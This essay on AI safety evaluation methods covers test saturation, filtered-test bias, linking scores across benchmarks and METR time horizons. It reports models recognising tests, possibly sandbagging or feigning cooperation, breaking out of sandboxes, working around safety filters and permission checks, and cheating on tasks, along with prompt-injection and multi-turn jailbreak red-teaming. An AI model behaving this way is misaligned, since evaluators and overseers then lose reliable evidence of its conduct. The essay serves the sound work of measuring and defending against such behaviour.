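When a model scores well on a behavior test, the developer has to ask whether it has learned to behave safely or has recognized the test. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes two ways a model could exploit this recognition. It could deliberately do badly on a capability test, which evaluators call sandbagging, or appear more cooperative on a behavior test than it really is. Both would make the model look safer than it is, sandbagging by producing a false failure on a rule-out test and feigned cooperation by pushing a behavior score towards the ceiling.

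The problem has become more prominent over the past year or so. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when people were testing it. The later overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* notes that outside reviews of Opus 4.6 also found that it recognized tests. Evaluators can't detect every case by reading a model's output, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5 recognized tests at a significant rate and did not always put this into words.

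Recognizing a test matters for safety only if it changes a model's behavior, and there is some experimental evidence that it does. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behavior, and that adding awareness reduced it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed awareness directly, but it doesn't tell us how large the effect would be in other models or tests.

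#### Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox

The sandbox test of Mythos 5.2 shows how much a result can depend on whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 broke out in 3.1% of its 1,800 scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3% of the same number, or about 56 breakouts against 59, a difference that chance easily explains. But Mythos 5.2 was also more suspicious that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict, Help Net Security reports. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

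Suppose that Mythos 5.2 never broke out when it suspected a test, so that every breakout happened in the remaining scenarios. The rate in those scenarios would be 3.1% divided by their share of the total:

| Share of scenarios in which the model suspected a test | Breakout rate in the other scenarios |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 96% | 78% |

This is a worst case because it assumes that suspicion prevents every breakout, but it shows that the same score is compatible with very different behavior in real use. If an unsuspecting Mythos 5.2 were as willing to break out as Mythos 5 (39%), suspicion would have to prevent breakouts in 92% of scenarios to explain the entire improvement.

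There are good reasons to doubt that recognition explains so much. Mythos 5 also recognized many tests, yet it broke out far more often. Opus 5.5 had almost the same low rate as Mythos 5.2, though it voiced less suspicion. A model that considers whether it is being tested hasn't necessarily concluded that it is, and the institute's 96% comes from different scenarios, so it doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's result. Some models might behave worse when they suspect a test, because they think nothing real is at stake. The improvement since Mythos 5 is therefore probably at least partly real, but the test alone doesn't show how much of it would carry over to ordinary use.

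The comparison with Opus 5.5 is harder to defend. If suspicion lowered the rate for both models but more for Mythos 5.2, the newer model could be less safe in real use despite the tie. An evaluator comparing successive models on a behavior test would need to know that they recognize the test about equally often, or measure how recognition affects each model.

One way to check whether recognizing a test improves a model's score is to compare scenarios in which the model voices suspicion with those in which it doesn't. This is easy but unreliable, because models don't always voice their suspicion and the scenarios that arouse it may differ in other ways. For example, a task that a model can solve only by escaping may look artificial and also be unusually tempting. A better method is to run the same scenarios twice, once normally and once while suppressing the activity inside the model that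 represents awareness of a test. If the model behaves worse with this activity suppressed, recognition was probably improving its score. Anthropic used this method, known as steering, on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Steering can also disturb other parts of a model's processing, so a control that suppresses unrelated activity is important.

Developers can also monitor models during real work. Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or launching other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. This evidence is less likely to be distorted by the model recognizing a test, but the rate can't be compared with the sandbox results because ordinary tasks rarely give a model a reason to break out.

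Outside evaluators often can't apply steering, because it requires access to a model's internal workings. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that without such access governments and independent evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. They would have the developer's reported high scores but no way to check whether the model would behave as well outside the test.

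## Setting the difficulty of a test so that it keeps room above the best model

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that a developer's claim that a model is "safer than its predecessor" means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. The tests can support that claim only if the predecessor's score left room for a better one. Evaluators can check this before they run the new model, and they can build a test that keeps this room for more than one release.

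### A procedure

1. Run the reference model first and state its headroom. If it passes 970 of 1,000 items, the headroom is 3 percentage points, give or take about one point. Subtract whatever faulty items and marking errors take up. With a judge that rejects 1% of good answers, only about 2 points are left.
2. Decide on the smallest difference that matters before seeing any results from the new model. A developer might decide, for example, that it needs to detect a halving of failures, from 3% to 1.5%.
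3. Work out the sample this requires. By the formula given earlier, it takes about 1,530 trials per model, so the 1,000-item test is too small even though the difference fits within the headroom. With harder items, 30% of which the reference model failed, about 120 trials would be enough to detect a halving.
4. Build items at several levels of difficulty, including some that no current model passes.
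5. Write down which scores will lead to a revision of the test and which will end its use for claims of improvement.
6. Run both models under the same conditions and report each level of difficulty separately.
7. Keep the old version running after its replacement arrives, to catch declines.

General advice on sample size can't replace the third step. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic's guide for grant applicants, suggests at least 1,000 items for simple single-turn tests and at least 100 for complex conversations. Suppose a reference model fails 10% of 100 conversations, and its successor's true failure rate is half that. With one trial per item, the test would miss the improvement about three times in four. With 1,000 single-turn items and a reference model that fails 3% of them, the test would miss a successor that fails half as often almost four times in ten. The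 guide also recommends several attempts per item, which helps if a model's answers vary from run to run.

#### Grading the items

Difficulty levels shouldn't depend on the models being compared. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes how the security lab Irregular sets them in FrontierCyber, a capability test in which models attack real phones, databases and networks. Before any model runs, Irregular places each challenge in one of four bands, from Easy to Elite, based on how many steps a working attack takes, how strong the defenses are and how many people have already examined the system. Afterwards it checks the predicted difficulty against the results. It also plants markers that show how far a model got, so a challenge that no model completes can still separate the models.

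For a behavior test, the difficulty levels could reflect how openly a request states its purpose or how hard the user pushes. Severity is a poor substitute because the gravest requests are often the easiest to recognize and refuse. The test should still include items at several levels of severity, as Anthropic's guide recommends, so that readers can see how bad the failures are.

Items that no current model passes leave room for later models to score higher, but some may be impossible to pass. Before including one, the evaluator should have an expert write an answer that the judge accepts. Adding these items also lowers the average score even when the models haven't changed, so each difficulty level needs its own score.

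#### Revision and retirement

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) called for constant monitoring of tests for saturation. A numerical rule would make it harder for a developer to drop a test because its latest model did badly, or to keep one because its latest model did well. For example, the developer could start work on a new version when the headroom drops below three times the smallest difference that matters, and stop using the old version to claim improvements when the headroom is smaller than that difference. If the smallest difference that matters is 1.5 points, those limits are scores of 95.5% and 98.5%. The multiple of three is only a suggestion, and it should be larger if scores are rising fast or a new version takes long to build.

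The old version remains useful as a regression test, and Anthropic kept its standard requests alongside the harder ones in its report on Opus 4.6. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) gives another reason to keep the old version. A new test built from items that a model failed can leave out skills that the task requires but the model has already mastered, and the new test then can't detect the loss of those skills.

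### Ways to add difficulty

Evaluators can make a test harder in several ways, and each also changes what the score means. The best choice is usually the one closest to the risk in real use, even if another would lower scores more.

#### Stronger attacks

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* reported that the company's latest models had saturated commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI responded by using self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, to train a model to find new attacks.

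If a test is made harder by using a stronger attacker, the score depends on the attacker as well as the model. A new model can then score lower than its predecessor despite being more robust, if the attacker improved between releases. A comparison between the two models therefore has to use the same attacker for both.

A large number of successful attacks doesn't guarantee variety. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read. One automated tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model, and another found 4,282. The researchers retrained a separate copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with attacks that weren't in their training data. At worst, these attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy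 trained on the larger collection, compared with 11 of 40 against the other copy.

That difference could be due to chance, but the larger collection produced the weaker defense in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think this is partly because a tool tends to reuse a successful trick in new words. A test made from such a collection would have thousands of items but few kinds of difficulty. A successor that had learned to resist one common trick might jump from near the minimum score to near the maximum.

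#### Longer conversations

Anthropic criticizes single-prompt tests in its November paper because people often extract harmful information through gradual escalation. Business Standard recounts one of the paper's examples, in which a user disguises a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation can reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and react to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails the conversation if any of its answers is inappropriate.

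This scoring rule creates headroom even without escalation, because each message gives the model another chance to fail, as each rule does in a list of rules. Evaluators can separate the two effects by reporting the turn at which each failure occurred. Failures that cluster late in the conversation suggest that escalation matters, while a constant failure rate across turns suggests that the model just had more chances to fail.

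The simulated user also reacts to what each model writes, so two models no longer take quite the same test. A model that refuses firmly at the start may never receive the hardest requests.

Testing models with longer conversations can also change their ranking. The blog post *Single-Prompt Safety Scores Are Measuring the Wrong Thing* reports a Cisco study of 15 commercial models that used about 30,000 single prompts and about 7,000 multi-turn attacks. The two kinds of test ranked the models quite differently, and the success rate of multi-turn attacks reached 88%. Single prompts and conversations therefore probably test different things. But if some single-prompt scores were bunched near the ceiling, chance could account for part of the difference in rankings.

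#### Harmless requests alongside harmful ones

The paper's other main criticism is of the refusal rate. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get full marks on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail a person in crisis who needs support. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic wants developers to measure both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

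The company had made a similar mistake itself. In 2023 it described models that scored exactly 0 on a test of social bias, which means no bias, because they had not answered the questions.

Adding harmless requests can separate models that are tied on harmful ones. In *RefusalBench*, a test based on biological research, nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts. Their refusal rates for harmless prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs every adversarial prompt with a corresponding harmless one, which makes it harder for a model to score well by reacting to the topic alone.

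The extra headroom in such tests can show whether a new model is less overcautious than the old one, but not whether it resists misuse better. Evaluators should therefore publish separate rates for overcaution and misuse, not only a combined score.

#### Repeated attempts and more rules

An evaluator can also run each item several times and require the model to pass every time. This lowers the score of a model that fails at random. But if a model always fails the same 1% of items and always passes the rest, its score stays at 99% however many times the evaluator repeats the test. The rule rewards consistency, so it suits risks such as a persistent attacker, who needs the model to fail only once.

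Adding rules to each prompt also creates headroom, but the score then partly reflects how well a model copes with the load.

#### Realistic agent tasks

Agent tasks can reveal behavior that a single prompt would not, but their scores also depend on what the model can do and what it knows about the rules. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes Siren, in which Claude models do routine work in deliberately weakened sandboxes with something useful outside. In more than 1,700 scenarios, recent models accessed, tried to access or looked outside the sandbox 21% to 32% of the time. The rate dropped to about 2% or less when their instructions described the sandbox and its rules, so most of the headroom came from leaving the rules unstated. Without stated rules, the test measures whether a model infers a limit and respects it, rather than whether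 it obeys an explicit rule.

The definition of failure also affects how much room a test leaves. ETV Bharat, apparently using a narrower definition, reports that Claude Mythos 5 "went rogue" in 25.8% of cases and the newest models in only 0.6% to 1.6%. The broader count, which includes merely looking outside a sandbox, leaves more room to compare the newest models. But looking may do no harm, so a drop in that count is less certain to mean that a model is safer.

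Realistic scenarios are also meant to keep models from recognizing that they are being tested. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts, but still thinks its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe.

### The bias from keeping items that the reference model failed

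A quick way to get hard items is to keep only the ones that the reference model failed, but this makes the comparison unfair to that model. Suppose two equally good models each pass 90% of 1,000 items, and their failures are independent. An evaluator keeps only the 100 items that the first model failed, so the first model now scores 0%. Because the second model's failures are unrelated to the first's, it failed only about 10 of these 100 items and scores about 90%. The selection has created a gap of about 90 points between two equally good models.

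If the first model is the reference and the second is its successor, the successor looks like a huge improvement. Even a worse successor that passed 80% of the full test would lead by 80 points.

#### Fresh runs

The evaluator can discard the first model's original answers and run it again on the 100 items. How much this helps depends on why the model failed them:

| Cause of the first model's failures | First model, original answers | First model, fresh run | Second model |
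|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, equally likely on every item | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Half chance, half weaknesses of its own | 0% | 47% | 90% |
| Weaknesses of its own | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Difficulty that both models share | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, the model always fails 50 items and has about a 5% chance of failing each of the other 950, which produces about 50 more failures. On a fresh run, it fails the same 50 items again but passes nearly all of the others it failed the first time.

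A fresh run therefore removes only the bias that comes from chance. In the first row, it removes all the bias, but the selected items turn out to be no harder than the rest. Where the model has weaknesses that other models don't share, the comparison remains unfair no matter how many times the evaluator repeats the run.

#### Evidence from filtered tests

Phang, Chen and colleagues studied this bias with 18 language models and four datasets in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used each model in turn as a filter by training simple classifiers on its internal representation of the text and removing the items these classifiers usually got right. They then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining items.

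The filtered items were harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. But almost every model fell in the ranking when its own base model was the filter, and none rose. The ranking also changed depending on which unrelated model was the filter. On MNLI and a similar dataset, strong filters squeezed the scores into a range of about 35% to 45%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing, so a floor effect replaced the ceiling effect.

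Phang and colleagues found signs of the same bias in ANLI, a dataset for which people wrote items to fool a particular model. In the two rounds that targeted RoBERTa-Large, most models scored no better than guessing. RoBERTa-Large scored markedly worse than guessing, so the selection must account for at least part of its low score. All these models were small by current standards, and the tests measured capability, but the same reasoning applies to any test that evaluators filter in this way.

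*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) tested each candidate question on leading models and rejected those that the models answered correctly. The low scores of those models are therefore partly a result of the filter, and later models have an advantage over them simply because the questions were not filtered against the later models. The filter may also account for some of the model overconfidence that the paper reports, because it removed questions on which high confidence would have been justified.

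Filters of this kind also tend to keep faulty items, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. When Phang and colleagues filtered with stronger models, human annotators had agreed less about the items that remained. Zhai and colleagues later found many errors in Humanity's Last Exam, which fits this pattern.

Selecting questions by how models respond to them can also favor those models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused. This helps ensure that the questions are recognizably harmful, but it may raise those families' safety scores. Two of the families did score higher than a comparison group, but both were already known for strong safety training. To separate the two explanations, the study adjusted for each model's and each question's average before looking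 for a family advantage. Evaluators could use the same adjustment on other filtered tests.

#### Letting other models choose

Evaluators can select the items using a panel of models that excludes the two they want to compare. If the panel is unrelated to either model, the selection doesn't favor one of them by design. But the test becomes harder only if different models tend to fail on the same items. In the thought experiment, a third model with independent failures would select 100 items on which both of the others still scored about 90%.

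Panels of filter models have other limits. Phang and colleagues suggest using them, but warn that a panel takes far more resources and still tends to select items with disputed answers. *Keeping Up with the Language Models* (2023), which extended a test of social bias, used three models as filters, and one misjudged more items than the others. The weakest model can have the most influence on the test unless evaluators take equal numbers of items misjudged by each model. A panel may also include relatives of the reference model, which are likely to share its weaknesses.

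Another option is to keep every item that either of the two models failed. In the thought experiment, that gives about 190 items, and each model scores 47%. This is fair to both, but each still has the same 100 failures, so the lower scores provide no new evidence about which is better. Any third model would also have an unfair advantage.

For safety tests, the most practical approach is probably to write new items modeled on the reference model's failures. If the reference model often complies with harmful requests framed as fiction, the evaluator can write new requests of that kind and give them to both models. Choosing a category because the reference model fails on it still biases the comparison against that model, so the evaluator should also report results on a random, unfiltered sample.

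### Gray Swan's private tests and new attacks

The security company Gray Swan uses private test items and a regular supply of new attacks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 17 tests and has reports on 78 models. The company keeps the items private so that they stay out of training data, but there is too little evidence to show whether privacy delays saturation. It collects attacks through its Arena, a series of public contests in which people try to break AI models for prize money.

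Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that when Gray Swan's Arena opened in September 2024, skilled contestants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. Models have since become much more robust, and many are now agents. Gray Swan redesigned the Arena in October 2026, starting with a prompt injection contest for which it planned new scenarios every week.

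Its 2026 scores still vary widely. The table combines figures from the tracker and from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*:

| Test | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on ordinary tasks | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Prompt injection, broken within 15 attacks | 2.3% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 94.3% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |
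| November Arena contest, per attempt | 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra) | 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |

These differences are large enough to help a company choose between a strong model and a weak one. The test leaves much less room to show a difference between one of the best models and its successor. The cheating score is an average over 25 scenarios, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each variant of a scenario runs five times. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, is hard to distinguish from GPT-6.2 Astra.

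TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan's stated goal is a cheating rate "very close to 0%", because agents are tempted to cheat many times a day. To measure progress as the rate nears zero, the company would need harder scenarios or many more of them.

The prompt-injection test records a break if any of 15 attacks succeeds, which helps keep scores away from zero. If attacks succeeded independently, the best model's 2.3% would correspond to only about 0.16% per attack. Even with 15 attacks, the two best models are nearly tied, at 2.3% and 2.5%.

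Using contest attacks may bring back a mild selection bias. If Gray Swan keeps an attack because it worked on a model in the Arena, models that took part could do worse than newer ones that didn't. The company keeps models anonymous in its contests, which makes it harder to target a particular developer but doesn't remove this effect. Gray Swan also depends on skilled attackers, and its chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work.

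Outsiders can't check private test items for faulty questions. For Fortress, Scale AI compromised by publishing 500 of the roughly 1,010 adversarial prompts and keeping the rest private. New versions of a test also make it harder to track models over time. Gray Swan's changelog includes results from version 2.0 of its prompt-injection test, which can't be compared directly with scores from an earlier version.

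## Putting scores from different model generations on one scale

When a developer replaces a saturated test, the record of progress starts over. If the last model scored 99% on the old test and the next one scores 50% on the new test, the two numbers don't show which model is better. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes this problem in capability testing, where benchmarks saturated too quickly for anyone to draw a long-term trend line through their scores.

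Linking makes scores on the old and new tests comparable. The evaluator can keep some of the old items in the new test, or run at least one model on both tests. The evaluator can then use the shared items or models to measure how much harder the new test is and adjust the scores for the difference.

### Three models and two tests

Suppose each test has 100 items, and model A is too old to be worth running on the new one:

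| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A (oldest) | 50% | not run |
| B | 90% | 10% |
| C (newest) | 100% | 50% |

Assume also that the log-odds of passing equal the model's ability minus the test's difficulty, as in the item response formula with a discrimination of 1. The link then takes three steps:

1. Set the old test's difficulty to 0. Model A's log-odds on it are 0 and model B's are 2.2, so these are their abilities.
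2. Model B's log-odds on the new test are −2.2. Since B is the same model on both tests, the new test must be 4.4 units harder.
3. Model C's log-odds on the new test are 0, so its ability equals that test's difficulty, 4.4.

On this scale, C improved on B by as much as B improved on A. On the old test alone, the gains were 40 points and then 10. The old test also gave no finite estimate of C's ability, because a perfect score on 100 items shows only that C's ability is probably above 3.5.

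C's position depends entirely on B, whose scores are uncertain. With 100 items per test, the 95% interval for C is about 4.4 ± 1.0. If the developer replaced the test three more times and linked each pair of tests the same way, the interval for the newest model would grow to about ±1.9. Running several shared models at each change reduces this error and lets the evaluator check whether the two tests have the same discrimination, which isn't possible with only one shared model.

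A link works only if the shared models score well away from both extremes. If C had been the only model to take both tests, the evaluator would have known only that the new test was at least 3.5 units harder. Developers should therefore make the link before the old test saturates, and keep older models available for reruns. Shared items also provide no link if every recent model passes them, and if they have leaked into training data, they will make newer models look more able than they are.

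### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organization Epoch AI applies linking to dozens of benchmarks at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the two-parameter item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The slope reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they vary a lot, scores rise slowly as capability grows.

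Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Software then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. A model with scores on both an old and a new benchmark serves as model B, and chains of such models connect systems that never took the same test. To strengthen these connections, the researchers dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

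The fit determines only relative positions, so the researchers had to choose a zero and a unit. They gave WinoGrande, an old test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index uses different units. It places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations.

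#### What a saturated benchmark contributes

A saturated benchmark helps place older models on the scale but hardly affects the estimate for a new one. The method minimizes squared errors, so a benchmark's influence on a model's estimated capability depends on the square of the curve's steepness at that model's score. At a score of 99%, the influence is about 1/640 of what it would be at 50%.

Faulty items can make this small influence misleading. If they cap scores on a benchmark at 95%, the formula counts the missing 5% against the model and lowers its estimated capability. At the other end of the scale, Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them.

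The index also depends on how its makers divide their data into benchmarks. If they split one benchmark into two similar halves, it would count twice without any new data. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a test of computer science research, avoids some of these problems by fitting individual tasks. It also uses the margin by which each attempt beats or misses a human solution, which shows how close a failed attempt came.

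### Anthropic's index and the Mythos Preview trend

Anthropic built the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's public index, to judge whether its models were improving faster than before. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks connect the internal and public data, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with those from the public index.

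The company measures a change of pace using only models that set a new high on the index. It fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divides the later slope by the earlier slope. A ratio of 1 would mean no change. For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models the company used as the breakpoint.

That range is wide because the later line is based on only a few models. Mythos Preview's position was also uncertain, since most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic estimated the error by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. But it considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. The refits can't fully capture this uncertainty because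 they all use benchmarks from the same collection.

Tests for acceleration also produce many false positives. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method, which is similar to Anthropic's, still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Anthropic tried to guard against this by refitting the index as of each past release date, to check whether every new model would have looked like a break in the trend.

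The company said it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue, but later evidence suggests that it did. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the evaluation nonprofit METR found the AECI rising 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 for that ratio and notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 when METR included recent internal models. Because several models are above the old trend, the faster rise is less likely to be a fluke in one of them.

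The index can't show why progress sped up. METR thought AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the speedup. Naam cites two economists who found that growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the main evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

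### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure uses human working time as the common unit. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization estimates it:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, most of which involve software, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
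2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In symbols, with *t* for the human time and *h* for the horizon:

log-odds of success = *k* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *k* is the drop in log-odds each time the task length doubles. For a hypothetical model with a horizon of 4 hours and a *k* of 0.7, the curve gives:

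| Human time for the task | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

If a successor had a horizon of 8 hours and the same *k*, every chance of success would move one column to the right. The scale has no fixed top, because a task can always be longer. It also doesn't require shared models, because the difficulty of every task is measured in human time. METR's first study combined three sets of tasks this way, ranging from steps, which take a person a few seconds, to research problems, which take about eight hours.

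The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

#### A ceiling in practice

Even a scale with no maximum needs tasks long enough for the best models to fail. Suppose the 31 longest tasks in a suite each take 8 hours, and *k* is again 0.7. A model with a 64-hour horizon would complete about 28 of them, and one with a 128-hour horizon about 29. A difference of one or two tasks can't reliably show that the second model's horizon is twice as long.

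METR's real suite reached this point in 2026. In January, METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The intervals soon widened again for stronger models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

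Analytic choices also matter more near the ceiling, as they do when estimating ability from near-perfect scores. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in regularization, a technique that restrains extreme estimates. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied to claims that Mythos Preview had broken the chart by pointing out that the same tasks leave plenty of headroom at an 80% or 95% success threshold. This is true, but a stricter threshold only delays the ceiling effect. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours, two doublings below the 16-hour limit. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

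The other remedy is to add longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a suite's longest tasks are four times as long as the best model's horizon, the best model about seven months later will complete half of them.

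#### How far to trust the scale

Changing the tasks can shift the scale even when the unit is human time. When METR enlarged its suite in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days, largely because the tasks were somewhat different. Differences in tasks may also explain part of the gap between the 27-hour figure and earlier results.

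Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports a reanalysis of results from 26 AI systems, which found tasks of 2 to 30 minutes almost equally hard for them. A tenfold rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

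The trend is more dependable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as individual workers typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

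A long time horizon on checkable tasks also may not carry over to other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam compares horizons extrapolated from capability indexes with data on real work inside AI companies. Agents completed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success, so the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap that large.

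### Behavior measures without a fixed top

Developers can link behavior tests in the same way as capability tests, by running the predecessor model on each new version of the test. But behavior tests lack a natural unit such as human time, because the hours a person would need to write a harmful answer don't show how hard it is to get a model to write it.

One possible scale is the average number of uses until the first failure, which is 1 divided by the failure rate. A model that behaves well 99% of the time averages 100 uses until its first failure, and one that behaves well 99.9% of the time averages 1,000. This scale has no upper limit and makes the difference easy to grasp, but it contains no more information than the failure rate. By the rule of three, 500 trials without a failure show only that the average is probably above 167 uses.

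#### The effort an attack needs

Another possible scale is the time or money an attacker must spend to make a model misbehave. Gray Swan gave a rough measure of this kind when it observed that skilled contestants could usually break the best-protected models of 2024 within about a day. Unlike the pass rate for a fixed set of attacks, the time or money required can keep rising as models become more robust.

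Attacker effort also has a practical ceiling as a measure, because attackers eventually stop. Suppose 20 attackers each work on a model until they succeed or reach 40 hours, and three succeed after an average of 20 hours. The 20 attackers have worked 740 hours in total, or about 247 hours per success. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the 95% interval for the average effort runs from about 84 to 1,200 hours. With an interval that wide, an evaluator could easily fail to detect that a successor model was twice as hard to break. The assumption of a constant chance is also doubtful, since attackers learn as they go and may run out of ideas. A comparison between two models is fair only if the attackers are equally skilled and have the same tools.

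METR's expenditure horizon measures AI capability in money. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and the six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. Two older models made no real progress, so the measure has a floor where it can't distinguish between weak models. A safety evaluator could adapt the idea by comparing how much it costs to break each of two models. Those costs would still depend on the attackers' skill and on the price of AI, which changes quickly.

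#### Forecasting failures that the test never showed

A pass-or-fail test discards some information about rare failures. A model may have a one-in-a-million chance of answering one request harmfully and a one-in-a-thousand chance for another, yet pass both when the evaluator runs each once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses these chances, which an evaluator can calculate from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs.

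The method extrapolates from the requests most likely to produce a bad output to a larger number of requests. Suppose that, of 10,000 test requests, 100 have a chance above 0.001% of producing a bad output, 10 have a chance above 0.01%, and one has a chance above 0.1%. Each tenfold rise in the chance makes such requests ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, one request in 100,000 has a chance above 1%, and one in a million has a chance above 10%. Running each of the 10,000 requests once would almost certainly give a perfect score, even though a model with a million users would receive some of these riskier requests.

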